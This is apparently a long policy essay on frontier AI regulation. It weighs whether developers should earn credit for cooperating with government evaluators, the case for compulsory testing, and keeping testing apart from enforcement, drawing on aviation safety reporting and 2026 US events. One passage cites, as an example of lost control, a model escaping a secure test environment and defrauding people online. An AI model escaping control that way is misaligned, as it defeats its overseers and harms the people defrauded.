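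Suppose, for example, that compliance costs a firm $1 million a year, and that the expected fine for violation is $800,000 a year in the heavy group and close to zero in the light group. In any single year, violating is cheaper than complying. But a firm that keeps violating in the heavy group never leaves it and pays an average of $800,000 a year for as long as it stays in business. If complying there lets the firm spend one year in every three in the light group, it pays $1 million in each of the other two years and almost nothing in the third, an average of about $667,000 a year. The prospect of moving to the light group therefore makes compliance in the heavy group cheaper than violation, even though the fine alone would not.

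The firm in this example still breaks the rule whenever it is in the light group, so the regulator rewards its good behaviour by tolerating violations for a time. That may be acceptable for small discharges into a river. For AI developers, a regulator would do better to lighten paperwork and routine visits while still testing every dangerous model in full.

Harrington's result is also less secure than the arithmetic suggests. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) had people play firms in a laboratory and move between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, possibly because people do not calculate their best choice perfectly. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the result may fail when firms differ and the regulator does not know what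 compliance costs them. Both conditions probably hold among AI developers.

*Regulatory Dealing* offers another solution to the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some places to get better compliance in others. This resembles the case-by-case bargaining between American officials and developers in 2026. Such bargaining may work, but a developer cannot plan around an unpublished bargain.

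### Who has proposed credit for AI developers

OpenAI made one of the most direct proposals in a March 2025 submission to the White House. It suggested that companies could voluntarily share models with the federal government and receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on the security of frontier models. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would take an act of Congress. Participants would also get an easier path to government contracts and strong protection for the information they shared. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

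In August 2025 OpenAI made a similar request of California. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, it encouraged the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had signed a federal agreement a year earlier. Under this proposal, a developer could have met California's requirements just by signing, regardless of what it then gave the evaluators.

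By June 2026, OpenAI had changed its position. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) called for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models and opposed "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms (text reproduced and annotated in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI still wanted federal law to replace state rules on the same risks, but no longer as a reward for volunteering.

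Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a co-author of *Kicking the Tires*, had proposed a more detailed exchange. Under the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a developer that opts in to certification is protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse its models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on the proposal, a legislature authorises a commission to license private standard-setting bodies, which must be independent of the industry. These bodies publish safety and security standards, certify developers that meet them and audit each developer about once a year. The scheme rewards private certification, but a regulator could offer the same exchange for government testing.

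Ball considers the scheme "all upside" for developers, since any developer that prefers the existing law can stay out. Leicht objects in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the scheme relies on an overwhelming threat of lawsuits. Without that threat, developers would have too little reason to join, so supporters of the scheme would have a reason to leave bad liability law unreformed. Any credit that consists of relief from a burden has the same problem, because a regulator with few powers has little relief to offer. American federal regulators currently have few powers over AI models.

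State lawmakers have considered versions of the exchange. California's SB 813, backed by the non-profit Fathom, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman had planned a refined version for 2026 with a different type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Connecticut has gone furthest. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five certifying bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it entirely.

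*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, makes the more modest suggestion that policymakers align incentives to "recognize leading safety practices". It recommends safe harbours for outside researchers who evaluate models but does not propose one for developers.

### Whether credit would buy only a show of cooperation

A developer that knows what earns credit may do only that. It could earn the credit by signing an agreement and sending evaluators a finished product a few days before release. In certification schemes it could also look for a lenient examiner, because developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. LawAI calls this a key design flaw. In earlier comments on California's policy, LawAI warned that liability safe harbours are risky while nobody knows how large the dangers of AI are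 or how well the precautions work.

Supporters of credit can answer critics by proposing that regulators give it for what a developer did, such as giving evaluators a version of the model without safeguards and fixing the problems they found, and not for merely signing an agreement. Ball's safe harbour in *Putting Private Governance into Action* instead excludes developers whose conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and those that lose control of their own systems. His example of lost control, quoted in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, is a model that escapes from a secure test environment and starts defrauding people on the internet.

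Credit can also be partial. Khan asks whether compliance with OpenAI's proposed federal rules would be a safe harbour or "merely evidence of due care". A safe harbour would end an injured person's lawsuit, while evidence of due care would only make it harder to win, as in Connecticut's pilot. On his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball has discussed combining the two, with full protection for smaller harms and, above a certain size, only a rebuttable presumption that the developer took proper care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Developers would gain less from partial credit and so have less reason to join, but people with serious injuries could still seek compensation.

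Finally, the regulator can take credit away. In Ball's scheme, the private body may revoke a developer's protection for non-compliance, and the government may revoke the licence of a body that ignores violations. The threat works much like Harrington's heavy group if the developer expects to release more models and wants protection for them. It does not help people already harmed by an earlier model. For the worst of those harms, Ball has raised the possibility of holding developers retroactively liable, though he sees problems with both this and the rebuttable presumption.

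These answers are convincing for credit that a regulator can quickly reverse, such as fewer inspections or a warning before a fine, but much less so for a broad liability shield. In either case, a regulator can enforce the conditions only if it can find out what the developer gave the evaluators.

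## The case for compulsory testing without credit

If the law required developers to open their models to evaluators, regulators would not need to reward them for doing so. Complying would earn a developer no credit, just as passing a vehicle inspection does not reduce a driver's speeding fine. Refusing would bring a penalty, and the decision to release a model would depend on what evaluators found in it.

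Third Way, a centre-left think tank, set out this position in August 2026. It wants evaluators to decide before every major launch whether the model is safe, and a model that failed would not be released. Any order to block a model would be temporary and, where possible, reversible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to aircraft, which need a safety agency's approval to fly. He wants qualified outsiders to test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

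Members of both parties have introduced bills that would require outside review, including the FRONTIER Act and a proposal for testing at the Department of Energy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### What a developer would owe

Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside Amodei's essay, describes the duty in more detail. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In one version, a government agency could act against a developer if:

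- it had not completed and published the required tests and reports;
- its evaluator was not independent or qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the tests found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

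Under these rules, a developer that sent evaluators a finished product two days before launch would probably be breaking the law, while today that is unhelpful but legal. Much of the cooperation that supporters of credit want to reward would become a legal requirement.

To prevent abuse, the framework suggests that no developer should gain or lose for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. It also says that complying with federal rules should not in itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

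### Judging the model and judging its maker

Suppose two developers have each built a model that can help an amateur break into a water company's control system. One has worked with evaluators for years and the other has ignored them. An attacker could do the same damage with either model, so releasing the first one sooner because its developer cooperated would only expose the public sooner. The cooperative developer may well have built better safeguards, but evaluators can test those directly.

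Third Way applies this argument to the suspension of Fable 5. It objects that the order followed a report to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, rather than a systematic finding that Fable was more dangerous than other models. It asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers similarly capable. It bases that judgment on a comparison of the two models as coding tools, which is weak evidence of how much either would help an attacker. But the comparison doesn't affect Third Way's broader point that customers and the public can rely on a model's clearance only if officials based it on evidence about the model rather than on the developer's relationship with the White House.

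*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that some of the worst risks do not come from any single model, which is the main reason to examine the developer as well. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch such failures. Two models that are fairly safe separately could be dangerous together if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other has knowledge of biological weapons. Evaluators who tested only the newest model would miss these risks.

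These examples show that a developer's conduct affects risk, but the conduct is mostly security and internal management. A company can cooperate generously with evaluators and still be careless with its secrets. Lawmakers can regulate security directly, as Anthropic's framework proposes, rather than use cooperation with testing as a substitute. The case for ignoring a developer's record is strong for decisions about releasing a particular model. It is weaker for deciding which company to inspect next, because the regulator has to guess about things that no evaluator has tested.

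### Who would collect the credit

The largest developers already take part in testing. If regulators cut their fines by 30% in return, these companies could claim the discount without giving evaluators anything new, and the fines would deter them less.

Supporters of credit can reply that developers who volunteer for testing may stop, and that regulators could reserve credit for deeper access than developers now give. These are fair points, but they do not justify giving credit just for signing an agreement, as OpenAI asked California to do in 2025.

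Smaller developers have a different problem, because they can earn credit only if an evaluator has time to test their models. Third Way considers $15 million too small a budget for CAISI to test models systematically, and the Associated Press later reported an even lower figure. An office that small will sensibly concentrate on the most capable models, most of which come from the biggest companies. A smaller company could offer complete access, wait months for a reply and finish the year with no record of cooperation. Regulators could give credit for the offer alone, but careless developers would make the same offer because they would probably never have to provide the access.

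A legal duty can also favour large companies. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small ones, but a growing company would face the full cost of testing and audits as soon as it crossed them. Khan calls such requirements a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the top tier, and notes that their effect on competition depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Public funding for the tests would partly answer that criticism.

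### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because an evaluator needs people who understand the most advanced models, and nearly all of those people have worked for the developers. Khan therefore considers it almost unavoidable that staff will move back and forth between evaluator and developers, and wants rules that keep them away from their former employers' models and make them wait before taking jobs in the industry.

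Khan worries even more about who designs the tests. If CAISI develops its methods together with the developers and relies on measurements they supply, the companies will help decide what counts as dangerous, whatever the law requires. She recommends that the agency publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

Credit for cooperation would make regulatory capture more damaging. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack, another team can repeat the test to check the result, but a judgement that a developer was open and helpful is much harder to check. An evaluator who has worked happily with a company's engineers for two years may find it difficult to give them a bad mark, especially if it would increase the company's next fine.

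Anthropic's June framework proposed that government agencies rate private evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October had no licensing or standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

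These arguments rest on incentives, and none of these authors has measured capture at CAISI or UK AISI. The most visible pressure on CAISI in 2026 came from politicians. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired the centre's new head within days of his appointment, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring. Compulsory testing would not end the familiarity between evaluators and developers, and it could give developers more reason to influence evaluators, since a bad result might then keep a product off the market. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason not to give developers credit for good behaviour that only the evaluator can judge, but it does little to justify making testing compulsory.

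### OpenAI's proposal for a test that cannot block release

A duty to submit a model for testing can leave the developer free to release it whatever the result. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 proposes such a duty. According to Khan's analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release once it had enough experts and equipment. It could recommend changes but not stop a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

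Khan thinks this makes "mandatory" testing close to "advisory". She describes the arrangement as a well-funded government team of attackers plus a disclosure rule. She finds that workable for most risks, because a developer that ignored a published warning would damage its reputation and could face lawsuits. She considers it weakest for catastrophes.

The blueprint also sets a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model "without penalty". If CAISI can evaluate two models a month and three arrive, one goes out untested, even if it is the most dangerous of the three. The safeguard would be weakest when developers were releasing the most models. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of automatically letting the model through. Under the American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November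 2026, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government ran out of time.

A deadline also gives developers a reason to delay. A developer could answer questions slowly, provide a faulty connection to the model and wait for the period to expire. Lawmakers could pause the period whenever the developer caused a delay, but officials would then need a record of the developer's cooperation to determine who had caused it.

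OpenAI's blueprint uses liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket safe harbour. Khan objects that the blueprint does not define the standard of care a developer would have to meet, and that a lawsuit after a biological attack does not undo the attack. Liability can still make a developer more careful beforehand, but only if the developer expects a court to find it at fault, which is hard to predict without a standard.

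Supporters of a stronger duty would let the government block a model, though they accept that it could abuse this power. Third Way warns that the current administration or a later one could use it for reasons other than safety. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Bullock, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, said that limiting the power might make sense to people who did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic's June framework offers a better compromise for urgent cases. The agency could block a model immediately, but the order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

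### Minimal compliance, scarce staff and good faith

One objection to compulsion is that developers would do only what the law listed. Lawyers might replace engineers in answering evaluators' questions. This would matter because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, the public relies on developers to discover much of what their models can do. They add that if a dangerous finding brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

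Lawmakers can require some of the cooperation that testing needs. They can specify which version of a model the developer must provide and for how long, and require reasonable answers to relevant questions. They cannot easily require an engineer to suggest the unusual technique that would reveal a model's full abilities. But developers who volunteer for testing also have a reason to hold back if a bad finding can delay their launch. Making testing voluntary does not remove this reluctance, because it comes largely from what officials do with the findings.

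The shortage of evaluators is a more serious objection. Third Way wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Khan expects funding to fall short mainly for hiring experts, who can earn far more in industry, and for building classified computer systems. Delay is also expensive because, according to Ball, developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. An overstretched evaluator would have to delay harmless products or let dangerous ones through. The shortage is a good reason to build up the evaluator before imposing a broad testing duty, but it is not a reason to prefer credit, which depends on the same few evaluators.

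A developer's good faith matters most for risks that testing cannot detect. Developers may use their most powerful models internally long before release, and Ball expects that future models may change daily or even continuously. A test at launch would miss much of this, so regulators would have to rely partly on what the company told them. Anthropic's framework would penalise false statements and protect employees who report problems, but those measures deter lying better than they deter silence about a danger that no rule requires the company to report. As with rewards for self-reporting, there is a case for giving credit to a developer that volunteers information the regulator had no right to demand and little chance of finding. This credit would be much narrower than credit for giving evaluators access.

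### Punishing a lapse

Even under a strict duty, someone has to set the penalty for breaking it. Suppose two developers each deliver a model four days late. The first had met every deadline for five years, while the second is late for the third time in a year. Anthropic's framework would make penalties rise with repeated violations, so the second developer would pay more. Supporters of compulsory testing can consistently accept this, because the first developer is treated better for obeying the law rather than for being agreeable. They can also let a developer's history affect the size of a fine while keeping it out of the decision to release a model, where relying on it could put the public at risk.

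A harder case involves two first-time offenders that both gave evaluators the wrong version of a model. One noticed the mistake, reported it and helped repeat the tests, while the other said nothing until an employee exposed it. A fixed fine would treat them alike and give the next company no reason to report its mistake. If the law set a range of fines instead, officials would have to decide how much to reduce the first developer's fine for its candour, and they would need evidence of what each company knew and when.

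## The case for keeping voluntary testing apart from enforcement

To reward a developer for candour, regulators need to know what it told its evaluators. Supporters of separation would withhold that information from regulators, so a worrying test result would not lead to a fine or a delayed launch, and years of cooperation would not earn the developer a lighter penalty.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, came close to this position in May 2026. It endorsed Ball and Frazier's suggestion that companies share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would give the government time to prepare for threats through existing channels, without a new law. The institute warned that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

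Some people want to keep voluntary testing apart from enforcement because they worry that developers will hide things from an evaluator whose findings can hurt them, and that officials will misuse whatever power the findings give them.

### Why a developer might hold back

Evaluators learn most from testing a model without its safeguards, but those results can also do the developer the most damage. Suppose such a model breaks into a simulated hospital network. If the evaluators share the result only with the developer, the developer gets free expert advice on what its safeguards must block. If officials can use the result to delay the launch, the developer would have been better off submitting the finished product, whose filters might have hidden the ability, or submitting nothing.

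Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that, soon after President Trump signed his June 2026 order, analysts thought companies might have to rethink their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would judge a model risky and slow it down.

Later events do not clearly support this. OpenAI told the administration about Astra's cyber capabilities in August, only weeks after officials had limited the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have expected officials to find out anyway, and its openness about one model is little evidence of what other developers kept to themselves. But the threat of restriction evidently does not always stop a developer from disclosing a model's capabilities.

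### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar problem with pilots. It can fine them and suspend their licences, so a pilot who has made a dangerous mistake has good reason not to report it. In April 1975 the FAA started a voluntary reporting programme, and within four months it had arranged for the reports to go instead to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

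The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works. A pilot who misreads an instrument and descends below her assigned altitude can describe the event on a NASA form, which includes a strip for her name and contact details. NASA stamps the date on the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy. Its staff also delete anything else in the report that could identify her or the other people involved.

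NASA publishes findings from the reports and quickly alerts the FAA to urgent hazards without naming anyone. The FAA can then correct the chart or procedure that misled the pilot, but a binding FAA regulation, *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, bars the agency from using the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement against the pilot.

The FAA may still hear about the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. If she filed a report, however, the FAA will waive the fine or suspension, provided that:

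- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip lets her prove that she reported on time without showing the FAA what she wrote.

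Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still on them. It sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

The system therefore only partly separates reporting from enforcement. It keeps the contents of a report from the enforcers, but it also rewards the pilot for filing one, because the FAA regards filing as a sign of a "constructive attitude" that will tend to prevent future violations. The waiver is a form of cooperation credit with published conditions. Under full separation, a developer would get the confidentiality but no credit for cooperating.

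Pilots also have reason to trust the arrangement. The FAA reports that NASA has never breached confidentiality, and NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from working for the FAA or the airlines.

The FAA treats companies differently from individual pilots. Its *AC 120-66C* describes a policy of forgoing enforcement when a company detects, discloses and promptly corrects its own violation. This is in one way the closer model for AI developers, which resemble airlines more than pilots. But the company discloses the violation directly to its regulator, so the policy is a precedent for cooperation credit more than for separating testing from enforcement.

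### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots. Only five large American developers had testing agreements in mid-2026, so anyone who followed the industry could identify a company from a report that its unreleased model had completed a difficult simulated attack, even if the report didn't name the company.

A pilot usually reports a mistake after the plane has landed safely, while a pre-deployment test may reveal a harm before it happens. The FAA can correct a faulty chart without burdening the pilot who reported it, but the obvious way to correct a dangerous model is to delay it, which its developer will experience as punishment even if the regulator calls it something else.

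A waiver for inadvertent violations would not cover the worst case either, because a developer that releases a model after evaluators have warned it of a serious danger is acting deliberately.

AI regulators would also lose more than the FAA by ignoring the information, because government evaluators may be the only outsiders who see what a model can do before its public release. The FAA can also learn of violations from controllers, inspectors and other pilots.

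Finally, CAISSI is not as far from the enforcers as NASA is. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which suspended Anthropic's models in June.

### De facto licensing

Some critics would distrust officials' discretion even if every developer were completely candid. One of the best known is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute. In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), published just after the June suspension, he said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", and he worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". In August he told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

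Under de facto licensing, the law does not require a developer to get permission, but in practice the developer waits for it. When the president signed the June order, Dean Ball charged that it amounted to de facto licensing, and by the end of that month he wrote in Hyperdimensional that events had proved him correct. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same argument. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner with early access to a new model.

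The charge that the government has a licensing system fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for the administration's permission before the wide launch. But Meta seems to have released its models without asking anyone. Any such system appears to apply only to models with strong cyber capabilities.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence in the June order without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. An informal request avoids this obstacle because it gives a developer no order to challenge. The administration can also use laws written for other purposes, as it did when it applied export controls to Anthropic.

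That suspension also shows a limit of separation. It followed a report from Amazon's researchers, and nothing suggests that the government relied on its own pre-deployment tests. Even a strict ban on using test results would have left officials free to act on Amazon's report, just as the FAA can act on what it hears from a controller.

### Secrecy about the framework

Critics of the voluntary framework cannot check how much discretion it gives officials, because its text is not public. On August 4 the administration briefed a handful of invited companies and told them it would not publish the text. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they would know too little about what they were joining. Giving credit for participation would then be unfair to those companies.

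TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson who defended the decision by saying that even when material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group supports rigorous testing but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no outside oversight. It also believes the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against each other.

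In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on October 30 that it was withholding everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents this as a refusal despite the agreement.

The reply included an index of the 30 withheld records, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what it lists:

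- a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government offered as its record of the framework's legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming the trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a model.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists. It said it could not release even part of any record. No court seems to have ruled on these arguments.

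The index supports part of the critics' case. It suggests that officials were approving individual partners, as Altman had told his staff, and not merely receiving a list. The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began and some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Officials were therefore approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the practice.

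### Who directs the evaluators

A promise to keep test results out of enforcement gives developers little assurance if the evaluators answer to the people who restrict models. CAISI's independence was already in doubt by spring 2026. In April the White House forced out its director, a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials believed the administration's feud with the company was the reason, according to the Hindustan Times. In June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the executive order. The White House also told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

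In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA reported that they would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The offices of Cairncross and Kratsios had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so the plan would put senior evaluators under the people who had sought to restrict a model.

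In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, whereas Thierer feared that the centre would be too harsh. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

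The report does not describe the White House changing any finding. The administration may simply have wanted faster decisions after the confusion over Fable 5. But the centre no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice interference.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Critics who distrust officials' discretion can also point to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although it had nothing to do with testing. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated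 the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explain in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that the only technical justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. In it, the government assumed that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivering them, a claim it later dropped. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

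On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in this one covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

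On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The designation remains in force, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk.

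The Pentagon and the Commerce Department wanted different things from Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI praised Fable 5's safeguards, while the Pentagon treated other refusals trained into Claude as a threat to military operations. The two judgments concerned different restrictions for different users, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a developer cannot assume that a good record with evaluators will influence an agency that has other aims.

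Separation would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon did not need test results to act against it. The case better supports requiring written reasons and access to a court. Lin could compare the government's justification with its documents because the government had issued formal orders. She would have had much less to examine if officials had quietly asked Anthropic's customers to go elsewhere.

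### Dangerous findings and legitimate secrets

Full separation would put officials in an indefensible position if a test went badly. Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent and that anyone can get past its filters in an hour, but the developer releases it anyway. Officials would know about the danger but would have promised not to act. In the aviation system, by contrast, the FAA may act on urgent hazards and learns the names in reports of crimes and accidents.

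Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, contends that voluntary testing cannot replace national-security oversight. He told an audience in November that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job, MeriTalk reported. His bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the model, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Center for American Progress distrusts this administration but accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

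Supporters of separation can answer that a government can act on a finding without restricting anyone. It could warn hospitals and power companies, help them repair their systems and ask the developer to wait. This plan is reasonable for cyberattacks, because defenders can fix many of the flaws a model would exploit, but poor for chemical and biological weapons, where no comparable fix exists.

A serious argument for secrecy, which Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. She still objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so researchers and smaller companies cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

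The security argument is convincing for test questions, scores and unpatched flaws, but much less so for basic procedure, such as how a company applies, how long a review takes and what happens if the company declines. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An adversary would learn little about American cyber defences from the answers.

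### Would a partial separation work?

One compromise would let officials act on a dangerous finding but not punish the developer for revealing it. A regulator could delay the release of a model that helped people make nerve agents. It could not fine the company for an old security lapse if the regulator learned of the lapse only because an engineer had answered the evaluators' questions honestly.

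This would deal with the objection about dangerous findings but only partly solve the problem of candour. A developer about to launch a valuable product probably fears a delay more than a fine, so it would still have a reason to hide the abilities that worry officials most. But it could more safely admit past mistakes, near misses and weak internal controls. Those admissions are valuable because evaluators who test only the model would rarely discover these problems.

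Someone would also have to decide which disclosures deserve protection. In the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee from the FAA, the employer and usually a labour union reviews each report. If they all agree to accept it, the FAA will generally take no action against the person who filed it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If they reject it, that person may face enforcement. Because acceptance requires consensus, the regulator has a veto, and people must report before they know whether they are protected. A developer with a major launch at stake would want more certainty, which favours a short published list of exceptions over a committee decision.

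A narrower power could still be abused, so critics such as Thierer would have reason to accept it only if someone independent held the rest of the findings. The FAA did this by giving pilots' reports to another agency. The American government has been moving its AI evaluators closer to the offices that restrict models. While that continues, developers have little reason to believe a promise that their test results will stay with the evaluators.

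## Does a cooperative record predict safe conduct?

Regulators who give credit for cooperation mostly care about how carefully a developer behaves when no evaluator is present. They cannot observe that directly, so they have to infer it from what the developer does in testing. Economists call such an action a signal, meaning a visible action from which observers can learn about a hidden quality. The inference works only if careful developers cooperate more often than careless ones, and the usual reason they would is that cooperating is less of a burden for them.

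### What cooperation has to cost

Suppose full cooperation costs a careful developer $5 million, mostly in engineers' time. A careless developer would spend the same $5 million and lose another $35 million on repairs and delay, because evaluators would find faults it had left unfixed. If a regulator offers credit worth $20 million, the careful developer gains $15 million by cooperating. The careless one would lose $20 million, so it declines, and the regulator can tell the two apart. If the credit is worth $60 million, the careful developer gains $55 million and the careless one gains $20 million, so both cooperate and the regulator can no longer distinguish them.

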